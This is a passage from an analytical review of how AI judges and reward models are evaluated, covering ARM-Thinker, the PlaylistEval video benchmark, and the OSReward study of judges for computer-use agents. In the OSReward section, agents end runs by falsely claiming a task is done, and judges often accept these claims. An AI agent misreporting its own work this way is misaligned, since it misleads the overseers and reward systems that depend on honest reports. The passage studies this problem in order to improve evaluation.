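UnifiedReward's reported overall score of 66.1% does not match its scores on these parts. The other overall scores in the table are averages weighted by the number of pairs in each part. Calculated that way, UnifiedReward's overall score would be 71.2%, higher than ARM-Thinker's. Zhang and colleagues, who compared UnifiedReward with DT2IT-MRM, reported 63.0% for it, so its true rank is uncertain.

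Skywork-VL Reward, which has the same base model as ARM-Thinker and no tools, offers a clearer comparison. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists its VL-RewardBench score as 73.0%, about 5 points above ARM-Thinker's. Overlapping training data may have raised that score, but without those points Skywork-VL Reward would still be about level with ARM-Thinker.

Ding and colleagues also tested how well ARM-Thinker answers questions itself. It averaged 76.5% on four tests with large or detailed images, 9.6 points above the base model and close to the 76.1% of Mini-o3, a specialised zooming model. On V* Bench, they list DeepEyes at 83.3%, below ARM-Thinker's 86.4%, but Zheng and colleagues report 90.1% for DeepEyes. On six mathematics and logic tests, ARM-Thinker averaged 4.2 points more than the base model. Most of that gain came from WeMath (10.9 points) and LogicVista (8.7).

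### Whether GPT-4o had the tools

GPT-4o's results on VL-RewardBench are identical in every part to those that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark in 2024, when they gave the judges no tools. GPT-4o probably had no tools on ARMBench-VL either. The prompt that allows tool calls is for "agent-style models such as ARM-Thinker-7B", and the results table gives the base model's score without tools.

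The comparison is therefore between one judge with tools and several without. This is a fair test of complete systems, but it does not show that ARM-Thinker is better at judging from the same material. With tools switched off, ARM-Thinker scored 59.2% on ARMBench-VL, 4.1 points below GPT-4o. It is not known whether GPT-4o would have improved with tools, but the developers have since made this easier to test. The Hugging Face page for *ARM-Thinker* announces a feature in VLMEvalKit, an evaluation toolkit, that runs other models in the same tool loop.

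### Training data close to the test data

Ding and colleagues used DeepEyes data to teach ARM-Thinker to zoom. That data includes the V* training set, which comes from the same project as V* Bench. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), visual search questions make up about 22,000 of the 47,000 DeepEyes samples. V* Bench supplies part of the perception track in ARMBench-VL and is also used to test ARM-Thinker's own answers. Even when training and test questions differ, they can share a style of image, a type of question and a typical target size.

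MM-IFEngine and MM-IFEval also come from a single project, with Ding as lead author. The 19 text checks follow that project's scheme for checking constraints, so ARM-Thinker's tools suit the instruction track especially well. Only the document track takes its training and test questions from different sources, MP-DocVQA and MMLongBench-Doc respectively.

The gains follow the same order, with the largest on instructions, smaller ones on perception and the smallest on documents. Three tracks are too few to establish a pattern, and word counts are much easier to check with a tool than charts. But the results give little reason to expect gains as large on unfamiliar material.

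Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model, wrote the responses in the instruction track, so it was judging its own work. If it was lenient towards its own responses, as many judges are, its low score of 45.4% makes ARM-Thinker seem to have learned more than it did.

### The same models with tools switched on and off

Ding and colleagues ran both the base model and ARM-Thinker with and without tools. The models acted as judges on ARMBench-VL and answered questions themselves on the other tests.

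| Model | ARMBench-VL | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, no tools | 46.1% | 75.4% | 69.1% | 64.6% |
| Base, with tools | 44.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| ARM-Thinker, no tools | 59.2% | 82.2% | 76.6% | 70.5% |
| ARM-Thinker, with tools | 64.6% | 86.4% | 80.1% | 73.7% |

Tools lowered the base model's accuracy on every test, by 25.1 points on V* Bench but only 1.8 points on ARMBench-VL. The drop on ARMBench-VL was probably small because the model already scored at chance level without tools.

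Ding and colleagues attribute the base model's 25-point drop in accuracy on V* to its rarely calling tools, since it had no training that linked them to better results, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If the model called tools on fewer than a quarter of the questions, bad calls alone could not have lowered its accuracy that much. Either it called tools more often than "rarely" suggests, or the long prompt describing the tools and the required format disrupted its answers even when it made no call. If the prompt did disrupt its answers, part of what ARM-Thinker learned was how to cope with that prompt.

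Such losses are not typical of newer models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) gave tools to eleven recent VLMs answering scientific questions about images, and all eleven scored higher with them. Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 54.9% to 56.1%. Tools corrected 708 wrong answers but made 250 correct ones wrong. *AgroTools* (2026), a benchmark of farming questions, found that tools help strong models more consistently than weak ones. Both studies tested models on answering questions, not judging responses, but they suggest that the base model's losses reflect its size and age more than the effect of tools in general.

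ARM-Thinker keeps most of its improvement over the base model when its tools are switched off. With tools, it scores 18.5 points higher on ARMBench-VL than the base model does without them. It keeps 13.1 of those points without tools, and the tools add the other 5.4. On the other benchmarks, it keeps 6.8 of 11.0 points without tools on V* Bench, 7.5 of 11.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 5.9 of 9.1 on HR-Bench 8K. Its tool-free lead on ARMBench-VL is more than twice what the tools add, although Ding and colleagues describe the trained model without tools as comparable to the base model.

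This division depends on the starting point. When both models use tools, ARM-Thinker scores 20.3 points higher than the base model on ARMBench-VL and 36.1 points higher on V* Bench. Much of the V* gain came from recovering the points the base model lost by handling tools poorly. Someone choosing a judge would compare the best version of each model, and the base model is best without tools.

The 5.4-point gain is an average over the three tracks, and the ablation does not give a separate figure for each. The gain could come mostly from the programs that count words, since a gain of about 16 points on the instruction track and none on the two visual tracks would produce the same average. The gains on V* Bench and HR-Bench are smaller but consistent, between 3.2 and 4.2 points. They are better evidence that ARM-Thinker can use a crop, though they measure its own answers to questions, not its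 judgments of other systems' responses.

The ablation does not include VL-RewardBench, so the 17.7-point gain there cannot be divided in this way. An earlier result suggests that training to judge, even without tools, could explain much of it. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic models, which were trained to judge without tools, on the same benchmark. The version that compares two responses beat its base model by 9.2 points, and the version that scores each response separately beat its base model by 14.7. About 40,000 of ARM-Thinker's 46,000 supervised examples come from the LLaVA-Critic dataset.

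Testing a trained model with its tools switched off does not show how well the same training would have worked without them. Practice with crops may have taught ARM-Thinker to read whole images better, so some of the 13.1 points may also be due to the tools. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports a similar rise in a rerun of DeepEyes, whose accuracy on V* without tools went from 71.9% to 83.3% while it trained with them. To separate these effects, Ding and colleagues would have had to train a second copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same preference pairs without tools.

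## Judging when the evidence is a day or more of video

ARM-Thinker searches long documents for pages because it cannot process a whole document at once with the text still legible. The problem is much larger with video. No current judge can process 100 hours of footage, so a search procedure has to select a small sample of frames, and the judge receives only that sample.

Earlier tests of video judges, including *VideoRewardBench* (2025) and *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, mostly use clips of a few minutes. For *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song collected 457 YouTube videos in seven domains, such as history, drama and podcasts, with about 100 hours per domain. Judges picked the better answer in each of 630 pairs, 90 from each domain.

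### Building the answer pairs

Given two video segments of up to 30 minutes from the same domain, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question that requires both to answer. One history question connects the first digit of a cheque amount in one segment with the number of "no" votes on a scoreboard in the other. The questions identify people and objects only by their surroundings, so a judge has to find the scene to know what the question is about.

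Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a correct answer of three to five paragraphs, then four worse versions with increasingly serious visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture. A reader with only the transcript should not be able to spot these errors. Any two of the five versions can form a pair, so in many pairs the judge has to compare two answers that both contain errors. The answer with the milder errors counts as better.

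Other models screened the material, for example by removing questions that a model could answer from the transcript and checking the planted errors against the video. But the check for clues in the wording was lenient. Two models ranked the five versions without the video, and Islam and Song rejected a set only if both got the whole order right. A model can rank most pairs correctly and still get the whole order wrong, so some clues probably survived.

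Three people then rated each of 152 pairs. Their ratings matched the intended preference 93.0% of the time, and the majority agreed with it on 147 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.781. Qwen-3.7-Plus had already picked out short evidence clips for the raters, and the interface highlighted the differences between the answers, so they did not have to search for anything. The 93% is good evidence that the labels are right and that the clips contain enough to decide, but it is not a fair human baseline for judges that depend on an automatic search of 100 hours of video.

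### Cutting 100 hours down to 128 frames

The search works in four steps:

1. Software cuts every video into 30-second chunks and transcribes the speech.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk's frames and transcript into a list of numbers, and does the same for the question. Similar content gets similar numbers.
3. The search keeps the 64 chunks most similar to the question, or 32 minutes of video.
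4. The judge receives two frames from each chunk, 128 in all, plus the audio or transcript of those chunks.

As a baseline, Islam and Song skipped the search and spaced 128 frames evenly over the whole domain, about one every 47 minutes.

The search can miss the evidence in step 3, by choosing the wrong chunks, or in step 4, by choosing the wrong frames. If a label is on screen for three seconds, two evenly spaced frames from the right 30-second chunk will include it only about 20% of the time.

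### Accuracy with and without the search

The benchmark covers 17 judges, of which these are a selection.

| Judge | Frames from the search | Evenly spaced frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 73.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 67.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.7% | 49.2% |
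| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 47.8% | 49.0% |

The ranking at the top is uncertain, since chance could move a score on 630 pairs by 3 or 4 points. When the researchers ran each pair in both orders, Qwen-3.8-Max was right both times on 67.8% of pairs and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 65.2%, which reverses the top two places.

The scores in the right-hand column are surprisingly high. The correct answers cite between 2 and 15 minutes of video per question, so 128 frames spread over 100 hours would include an average of 0.04 to 0.32 frames from the cited passages. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 71.0% even though it almost never saw those passages. Videos in a playlist may share presenters and sets, so an unrelated frame might sometimes help, but clues in the wording probably explain more of the score. Even with the search, removing all the frames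 lowered judges' scores by only 2 to 7 points. A score of 75.4% therefore doesn't mean that the judge found and checked the evidence in three quarters of the pairs.

Several small judges scored below 50%, probably because of how the researchers selected the pairs. As in VL-RewardBench, they kept only pairs that at least one of two weak models got wrong. The longer answer is better in only 41.7% of pairs, so a judge that favours length will do worse than guessing.

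The table includes two of the three models trained as judges. VideoJudge-7B was trained on short video, and IXC-2.5-Reward on text, images and video. None of the three gained from the search. This is weak evidence against training models to judge, because all three are small and fairly old. Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer general-purpose model, reached only 56.7%.

### From one hour to 100 hours

Islam and Song also varied how much video the search had to cover. The shortest length, about an hour, included only the two segments that contain the answer.

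| Judge | Search within the right hour | Search over 100 hours | Evenly spaced frames over 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 73.6% | 67.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 63.9% | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% | 59.7% | 49.2% |

These judges lost 3 to 6 points when they searched 100 hours of video instead of one. Without the search, Gemma 4 26B lost 13.7 points over the same range, so the search becomes more useful as the collection grows.

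Better search could achieve higher scores than those in the first column, because even within the right hour, the judge gets only 128 frames and can easily miss something that lasts a few seconds.

### Where the strongest judges lost the evidence

To find out why judges failed, Islam and Song inspected 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. They assigned each error to the first step at which the deciding evidence was lost.

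| Cause | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search never found the evidence | about 61% | No frame showed the cheque or the scoreboard. |
| The search found the right chunk, but the frames missed the moment | about 15% | An on-screen label read "spiny dogfish", but it appeared in none of the 128 frames. The judges relied on a transcript passage about another species. |
| The judge had the evidence and reasoned wrongly | about 16% | A frame showed a grinding scene. All four judges preferred an answer that added a child and a purple flowering plant. |
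| The judge misread the frame | about 6% | A thermometer over a roast bird read 164. Three judges preferred an answer that gave the wrong reading. |

The remaining 2% or so were errors in the benchmark's labels.

The evidence was missing from the judge's input in about 76% of these errors, so a model that reads images better would fix few of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash judges 75.4% of all pairs correctly. If its errors divide up in the same way, fixing every misreading would raise its accuracy to about 77%, while fixing every search and sampling error would raise it to about 94%. The 94% figure is an upper limit, because a judge that receives the right frame may still misread it or draw the wrong conclusion.

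Tests with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite support the same conclusion. Sharper frames changed its accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Raising the reasoning setting from minimal to low increased accuracy from 51.7% to 59.2%, but the high setting added only another half point. Neither sharper frames nor more reasoning can show the judge frames that were missing from its input.

The breakdown is a less clear guide to how much a better search would help in practice. It counts each error only at the first step that failed, so an error falls under search even if the judge would also have misread the cheque. When the three weaker judges in the length test were given only the right hour, their error rates fell by between 8% and 19%, far less than 61%. These judges may be worse at using evidence, and many of the frames would still have missed the moment. A search would probably have to find the right few seconds,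 as well as the right half hour, to repair most of the errors.

The 100 pairs also come only from strong judges using one search design, where a fixed program runs a single query and the judge cannot ask for more. This design often fails to deliver the evidence, but the pairs do not establish that a judge directing its own search would find it.

### Better ways to search

Replacing the embedding model made little difference. Islam and Song measured how often each model ranked both of the needed segments in its top ten, out of about 288 segments in a domain. Their default model did so for 37.9% of questions and the best alternative for 37.6%. The default model found at least one of the two segments for 79.0% of questions, so for 41.1% the judge received only one.

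Searching by similarity may itself be a limitation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models*, give the example of someone asking where they left a spare key. Many moments in a week of video involve a key and so resemble the question, but only a few show where the person put it. Their method writes a caption for every short clip and has a model read each caption with the question to score how useful it is. On questions about week-long video, GPT-5 was right 75.2% of the time with this search, compared with at most 59.6% with methods based on similarity. The search reads over a million tokens per question, though another version uses far fewer. The method might also work less well for PlaylistEval's pairs, since a caption can easily leave out the colour or gesture that decides between two answers.

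Choosing frames more carefully helps too. In *LoopSeek* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), small models move through a long video and check whether each frame shows the evidence before a larger model answers. On one benchmark, where the evidence typically lasts 10 seconds, 26% of the frames that the search picked fell within it, compared with about 1.5% of evenly spaced frames, whether the model received 32 or 128 of those. Across five benchmarks, 32 chosen frames gave better answers than 128 evenly spaced ones (63.9% against 59.8%). But Wang and colleagues found that the search rarely reached evidence that filled less than 1% of the video. In PlaylistEval, the cited passages fill at most 0.25%.

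### Letting the judge direct the search

Islam and Song ran one test in which the judge fetched its own evidence. They used a Gemini feature that Doshi and Lučić (2026) describe in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*. It lets the model choose which part of a video to load, at what speed, and whether to use the frames, the audio or the transcript. Given the two correct segments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 65.9% with this feature and 63.9% with fixed frames, a difference that could be due to chance.

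They conclude that letting the judge search for itself does not close the gap with people. The test is too narrow to settle that, because it used one of the weaker judges and gave it the right hour of video, so the judge never had to find the right segments among 100 hours.

A judge might do better if it could search more than once. Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?*, tested an agent on finding scenes in large video collections from written descriptions, rather than on judging answers. It solved 9 of 11 tasks in each of three runs. In 46% of successful runs across all their settings, the target was not among the first 100 results of the first query, and the agent found it by searching further. PlaylistEval allows only one query. With a second, a judge that had found the cheque could use what it learned to write a better query for the scoreboard.

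More searching can also shift errors to a later stage. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studies agents that search for text and attributes only 22.8% of their failures to evidence they never retrieved. The agents that searched most had fewer of these failures, but more of their remaining failures came from mishandling the candidates they had found or overlooking a condition in the question.

The video agent had a similar weakness. It submitted 27 correct scenes and 59 wrong ones, many of the wrong ones before it had received the full description. Jäckl and colleagues told the agent whether each submission was right, so it could reject a lookalike and keep searching. A judge without a reference answer gets no such feedback and could base its verdict on the first scene that seems to fit.

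## Judging computer-use agents from screenshots

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. A run may take 100 steps, but the judge usually sees only a few screenshots. It can therefore lack the one needed to judge the run, just as PlaylistEval's judges often lacked the frame needed to answer the question. The judge also receives the agent's own account of the run, which may end with a false claim that the task is done. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 27 VLMs judge such runs.

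### How people labelled the runs

The researchers collected runs on live websites, an Android emulator, and Ubuntu and Windows machines set up with realistic files and accounts. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks and kept about 800 after checking one another's work. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks, and a filter removed runs disrupted by blocked websites, network failures or frozen software.

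Three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action in the remaining 1,128 runs and independently labelled each run a success or a failure. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled the others together. Excluding 109 runs with quality problems left 440 successes and 579 failures. A run counted as a failure if the agent gave an answer without finding or checking it in the environment, even if the answer was right. The judges' prompt includes the same rule.

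On this first reading, any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. If their errors were independent, each was right about 91% of the time, which is a rough human baseline for the judges.

The hard set has 284 of the 1,019 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Senior reviewers re-examined every candidate and corrected 18 labels. They also deliberately raised the share of failures, so the set has 86 successes and 198 failures.

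### Accuracy on the full set and the hard set

Every judge received the task, the agent's reasoning and actions at each step, and the last five screenshots. None had tools or could ask for another screenshot, so the study measures only passive judging.

| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Hard set: accuracy | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures rejected | Hard set: balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
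| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | 58.5% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
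| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

On the full set, the best judges are about as accurate as a single annotator on a first reading. On the hard set, every judge's accuracy is at least 20 points lower, and the mean is 52%.

A judge that labels every run a failure would be correct on 69.7% of the hard set, which contains 198 failures. Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge, has the same raw accuracy because it also labels 198 runs correctly (60 successes and 138 failures). Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two, at 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% for the judge that always answers "fail".

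Balanced accuracy also changes the order of the other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B trail GPT-5.5 by 8 or 9 points in raw accuracy but are slightly ahead of it in balanced accuracy. GPT-5.2's raw accuracy of 63.0% overstates its performance because it rejects most successes. The hard runs are difficult for all 27 judges, whose balanced accuracy averages about 60%, but much of the apparent gap between expensive and cheap judges arises because 70% of the runs are failures, which lowers the raw accuracy of lenient judges. With only 86 successes in the set, chance could also move a balanced accuracy by 5 or 6 points.

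Judges did worse at grading the quality of successful runs. Sun and colleagues had them rate whether the agent kept to what the user wanted and whether it wasted steps. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 63.5% on a measure where giving every run the same rating scores 50%.

### Failed runs accepted as successes

The most common mistake is accepting a run that stopped short of its goal, typically because the agent said it had finished. Sun and colleagues call such a run a false success. They had a VLM sort all the wrong verdicts by type and had people check its work. Accepting false successes accounted for two-thirds of the wrong verdicts. It was the most common error for every judge, making up at least 48% of each judge's wrong verdicts. Across all error types, judges wrongly accepted three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected, or about twice as many for the strongest judges.

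In some of these runs, the deciding evidence was on the screen. One task required the agent to run the command `git status`, which never appears in the terminal, but the judge accepted the agent's account anyway. In another, a plausible spreadsheet formula returned zero even though the visible source data were not zero. Other evidence was harder to read, as when an agent on a Yahoo Finance page misread a value and the period it covered. On the hard set, judges were worse at catching failures of perception or action, which they have to find on the screen, than failures of planning, which often appear in the agent's text.

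In long runs, the evidence may be missing from the last five screenshots. Sun and colleagues also tested eight judges on runs from OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks that checks results with hand-written programs. In runs of more than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Some of the disagreement between the judges and the programs may come from faults in the programs, and long tasks may be harder to judge for other reasons.

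Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 agent runs on phones and examined those that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that it had rejected, often because it relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 were failures that it had accepted.

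When verdicts are used as rewards, accepting failures is probably more harmful than rejecting successes, because it teaches an agent to repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent separately with each of two judges, both 88.8% accurate. On the easier tasks, the agent reached 42.6% success with the judge that accepted fewer failures and 39.9% with the other. This difference is only suggestive, since the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. Training with a rule-based checker gave 54.6%, which is clearer evidence of how much judges' errors hurt training.

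### Whether judges read the screen or the text

Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time to find out what the verdicts depend on. The last row of the table gives the random variation when a judge is run again on the same input.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
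| No red marker on the place the agent clicked | no loss | 5–7% |
| No reasoning text, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning or action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, with random sampling | stable | 6–9% |

Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text lowered accuracy far more, especially on the web, where the drop was several times the average. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, and that this is why a confident claim of success fools them. The earlier finding that a plausible explanation makes judges accept wrong answers about images makes this believable, but the input tests are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

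Every screenshot setting includes the final screenshot, which may matter most. The tests show that a judge gains little from a few more screenshots, but not how well it would do without any.

The text also gives judges evidence that the screenshots may lack. For example, it can record what the agent typed at step 4 when the last five screenshots don't show it. Removing only the reasoning lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, so most of the 7.2-point loss comes from removing the actions. If the reasoning mainly misled judges, removing it should have raised accuracy. The reasoning might still help judges recognise successes while making them accept more failures, but a change in overall accuracy cannot show that. A direct test would delete or reverse the agent's final claim and count how many more failures the judge rejects.

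Judges can also be too lenient when no agent claims success. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of similar tasks, then swapped the instructions so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong task. In one recording, someone draws a pentagon where the swapped instruction asks for a triangle. The judge sees screenshots and actions but no reasoning. On the harder part of this benchmark, Qwen 3.6 35B accepted 95.2% of the correct recordings and 56.1% of the swapped ones. The harder part was chosen using the mistakes of three open models, including an earlier Qwen, which probably makes the 56.1% too high. Even so, it seems that a judge may accept a workflow just because it looks complete.

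The phone study also suggests that judges don't need the agent's reasoning. Its simplest judge received the actions and 48 screenshots spread over the run, without the reasoning text, and reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the reasoning to a version with three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% but did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-72B's.

Using 48 screenshots instead of only the final one did help in that study, adding 2.4 to 7.0 points depending on the model. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a single-call judge more of the final screenshots from the OSReward runs. The judge's accuracy rose on the hard set but changed little on the full set. The flat result for one to sixteen screenshots may therefore be due to the many runs in the full set that are easy to judge from the end.

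### More thinking, repeated sampling and voting

Turning on extended reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a weak judge, by 2.8 points. Three stronger judges gained less than one point from more reasoning: 0.9 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude models were compared at a very high reasoning setting and the maximum, so their results don't show how well they judge without reasoning. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.4% between its medium and highest settings.

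Running a judge again with random sampling changes 6% to 9% of its verdicts but leaves its accuracy about the same. These changes are harmless for a benchmark average but add noise to a training reward.

A majority vote of the top three judges beats the best single judge by about one point but costs several times as much. The top judges agree with one another at a kappa of about 0.71 and tend to fail on the same hard runs, so a vote corrects few of their errors.

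Sun and colleagues also calculated what an oracle would score if it could pick, for each run, any judge in the pool that had the right answer. It would score 99%, which they take as a sign that a correct verdict is nearly always available and the difficulty lies in choosing which judge to trust. But this score is weak evidence of how much a smarter way of combining verdicts could gain, because an oracle can score high even with uninformative judges. One judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would give it 100%. Qwen3-VL-30B, which accepts 99.8% of all successes, and GPT-5.2, which rejects 92.2% of all failures, would together give it at least 95%.

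Changing the number of votes needed to accept a run makes a judge stricter or more lenient. In the phone study, GPT-5-mini judged each run by six methods. When three votes were enough, 90.0% of accepted runs were real successes, and 93.3% of all successes were accepted. Requiring five votes raised the share of accepted runs that were real successes to 95.1%, but lowered the share of successes accepted to 67.4%.

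Changing the judging procedure may help more than repeating it. Sun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, prompting judges to verify completion explicitly. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a verifier that almost never accepts a failed run, while two earlier judges had false acceptance rates of at least 45% and 22%. Giving the earlier judges the new verifier's underlying model helped only modestly, so most of the improvement came from the verifier's design.

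### What a verdict costs

At list prices, judging the full set once costs about $86 with Claude Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5, $8 with Qwen3.5-397B and $2 with Gemini 3 Flash. This is affordable for a benchmark but adds up quickly in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues give the example of a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task:

$$200 \times 16 \times 16 = 51{,}200 \text{ verdicts}$$

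At the same prices, those verdicts would cost about $4,300 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $100 with Gemini 3 Flash.

### OS-Shepherd: training on verdicts that judges agree on

Sun and colleagues trained two cheaper reward models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, from Qwen3.5 models of those sizes. The 1,019 benchmark labels had taken about 800 hours of human work, so labelling the training data by hand was impractical. Instead, they had several strong VLMs judge each run, varying the number of screenshots. They kept the roughly 85% of runs for which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented.

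This produced about 96,600 examples, each with a verdict and one judge's written reasoning, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The models first learned to imitate these examples, then underwent brief reinforcement learning (GRPO) on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that the model judged wrongly by default but sometimes got right when sampled repeatedly. A verdict that matched the agreed label received 1 point, a wrong verdict in the right format received 0.1, and anything else received 0.

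| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Full set: balanced accuracy | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures rejected | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B (base) | 76.7% | 79.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 39.4% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.3% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (base) | 82.2% | 83.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% | 51.1% | 60.3% |
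| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 85.6% | 68.6% | 60.1% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 65.2% |

Training helped the smaller model most, reducing the share of hard failures it accepted from 86% to 42%. The larger model is slightly better on the hard set and no better on the full set.

Most of the improvement seems to come from a stricter threshold. The signal detection formulas used for JUPE separate a judge's ability to tell successes from failures ($d'$) from its overall leniency ($c$). For the 35-billion-parameter model on the full set,

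$$d'_{\text{before}} = 0.66 - (-1.43) = 2.09, \qquad d'_{\text{after}} = 1.09 - (-1.04) = 2.13$$

while $c$ moves from −0.39 to 0.03, from lenient to neutral. On the hard set $d'$ goes from 0.65 to 0.74. For the 9-billion-parameter model $d'$ even falls on the full set, from about 2.5 to 2.2, though the first figure rests on only about five successes that the base model rejected. Sun and colleagues say something similar about the reinforcement learning stage alone, that it changes which errors the model makes more than how many. A stricter threshold is still worth having, because a judge that only answers "success" or "fail" has no dial to turn.

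OS-Shepherd-9B costs $1.36 for the full set, between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of what the frontier judges cost. Gemini 3 Flash is much closer in price, at $2.02. It has lower raw accuracy than OS-Shepherd-9B on the hard set but higher balanced accuracy on both sets. The case for OS-Shepherd-9B is that it rejects more failures and that a laboratory can run it on its own computers.

The same shift appears on three older benchmarks whose tasks were not in the training data: OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena. On the first two, where most runs succeed, OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than general Qwen models with up to 397 billion parameters, but its balanced accuracy was roughly unchanged.

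The agreement filter cannot remove an error that all the teachers share. If they all mistake a failed run for a success, it enters the training data with that label, and the reinforcement learning stage then gives the model a lower reward for rejecting it. This is a serious risk because the same study found that strong judges make errors on the same runs, mostly by being too lenient. The filter also discards the runs on which judges disagree, the ones a new judge most needs to learn from. Sun and colleagues say that the labels proved reliable in practice, but they give no measured error rate.

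Measured against human labels, OS-Shepherd rejects 86% of failures on the full set at both sizes, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows that it did not simply copy its teachers' leniency. These results cannot show how many of its remaining errors it inherited, but one could find out by having people label a random sample of the runs on which all the teachers agreed. According to the model card, OS-Copilot's *OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B*, the model may still miss failures that depend on fine visual detail, a weakness the general judges share.

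### The same kind of recording, judged with tools

Two later studies let judges search a recording instead of reading a fixed selection from it. The judge in *VeriCUA* can pick out screenshots, enlarge parts of them, extract text and search the action log. With Gemini 3 Flash, this raised accuracy on OSReward's hard set from 57.0% to 70.4%, but balanced accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 68.3%. So most of the gain on the hard set again came from the judge being stricter. On the full set, balanced accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.3%. The search used roughly 350,000 tokens per run, about ten times as many as three passive judges combined.

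The effect in *AgentHorizon* was larger and depended on the model. With a coding tool to inspect the recording, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the harder part rose from 68.6% to 80.9%. Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% when it received the whole recording at once to 70.4% with tools. Lù and colleagues note that the two set-ups also differ in other ways, including how they manage long inputs, so the cause of either change is uncertain. Half of these recordings have more than about 120 steps, so a capable judge can gain much more from searching them than from searching a run that can be judged from its last five screenshots.

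No search of a recording can recover evidence that the recording lacks, such as proof that the agent saved an edited document.

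## Judges that inspect the live computer before deciding

Suppose an agent has to export a presentation to the desktop as an image called res.png. Its last screenshot shows the presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, and could look the same whether the export worked, failed without a warning or saved the wrong slide. A judge that sees only identical screenshots would have to give all three runs the same verdict, so it would be wrong about at least one, however well it reads the screen. To tell which happened, the judge has to find the file and open it.

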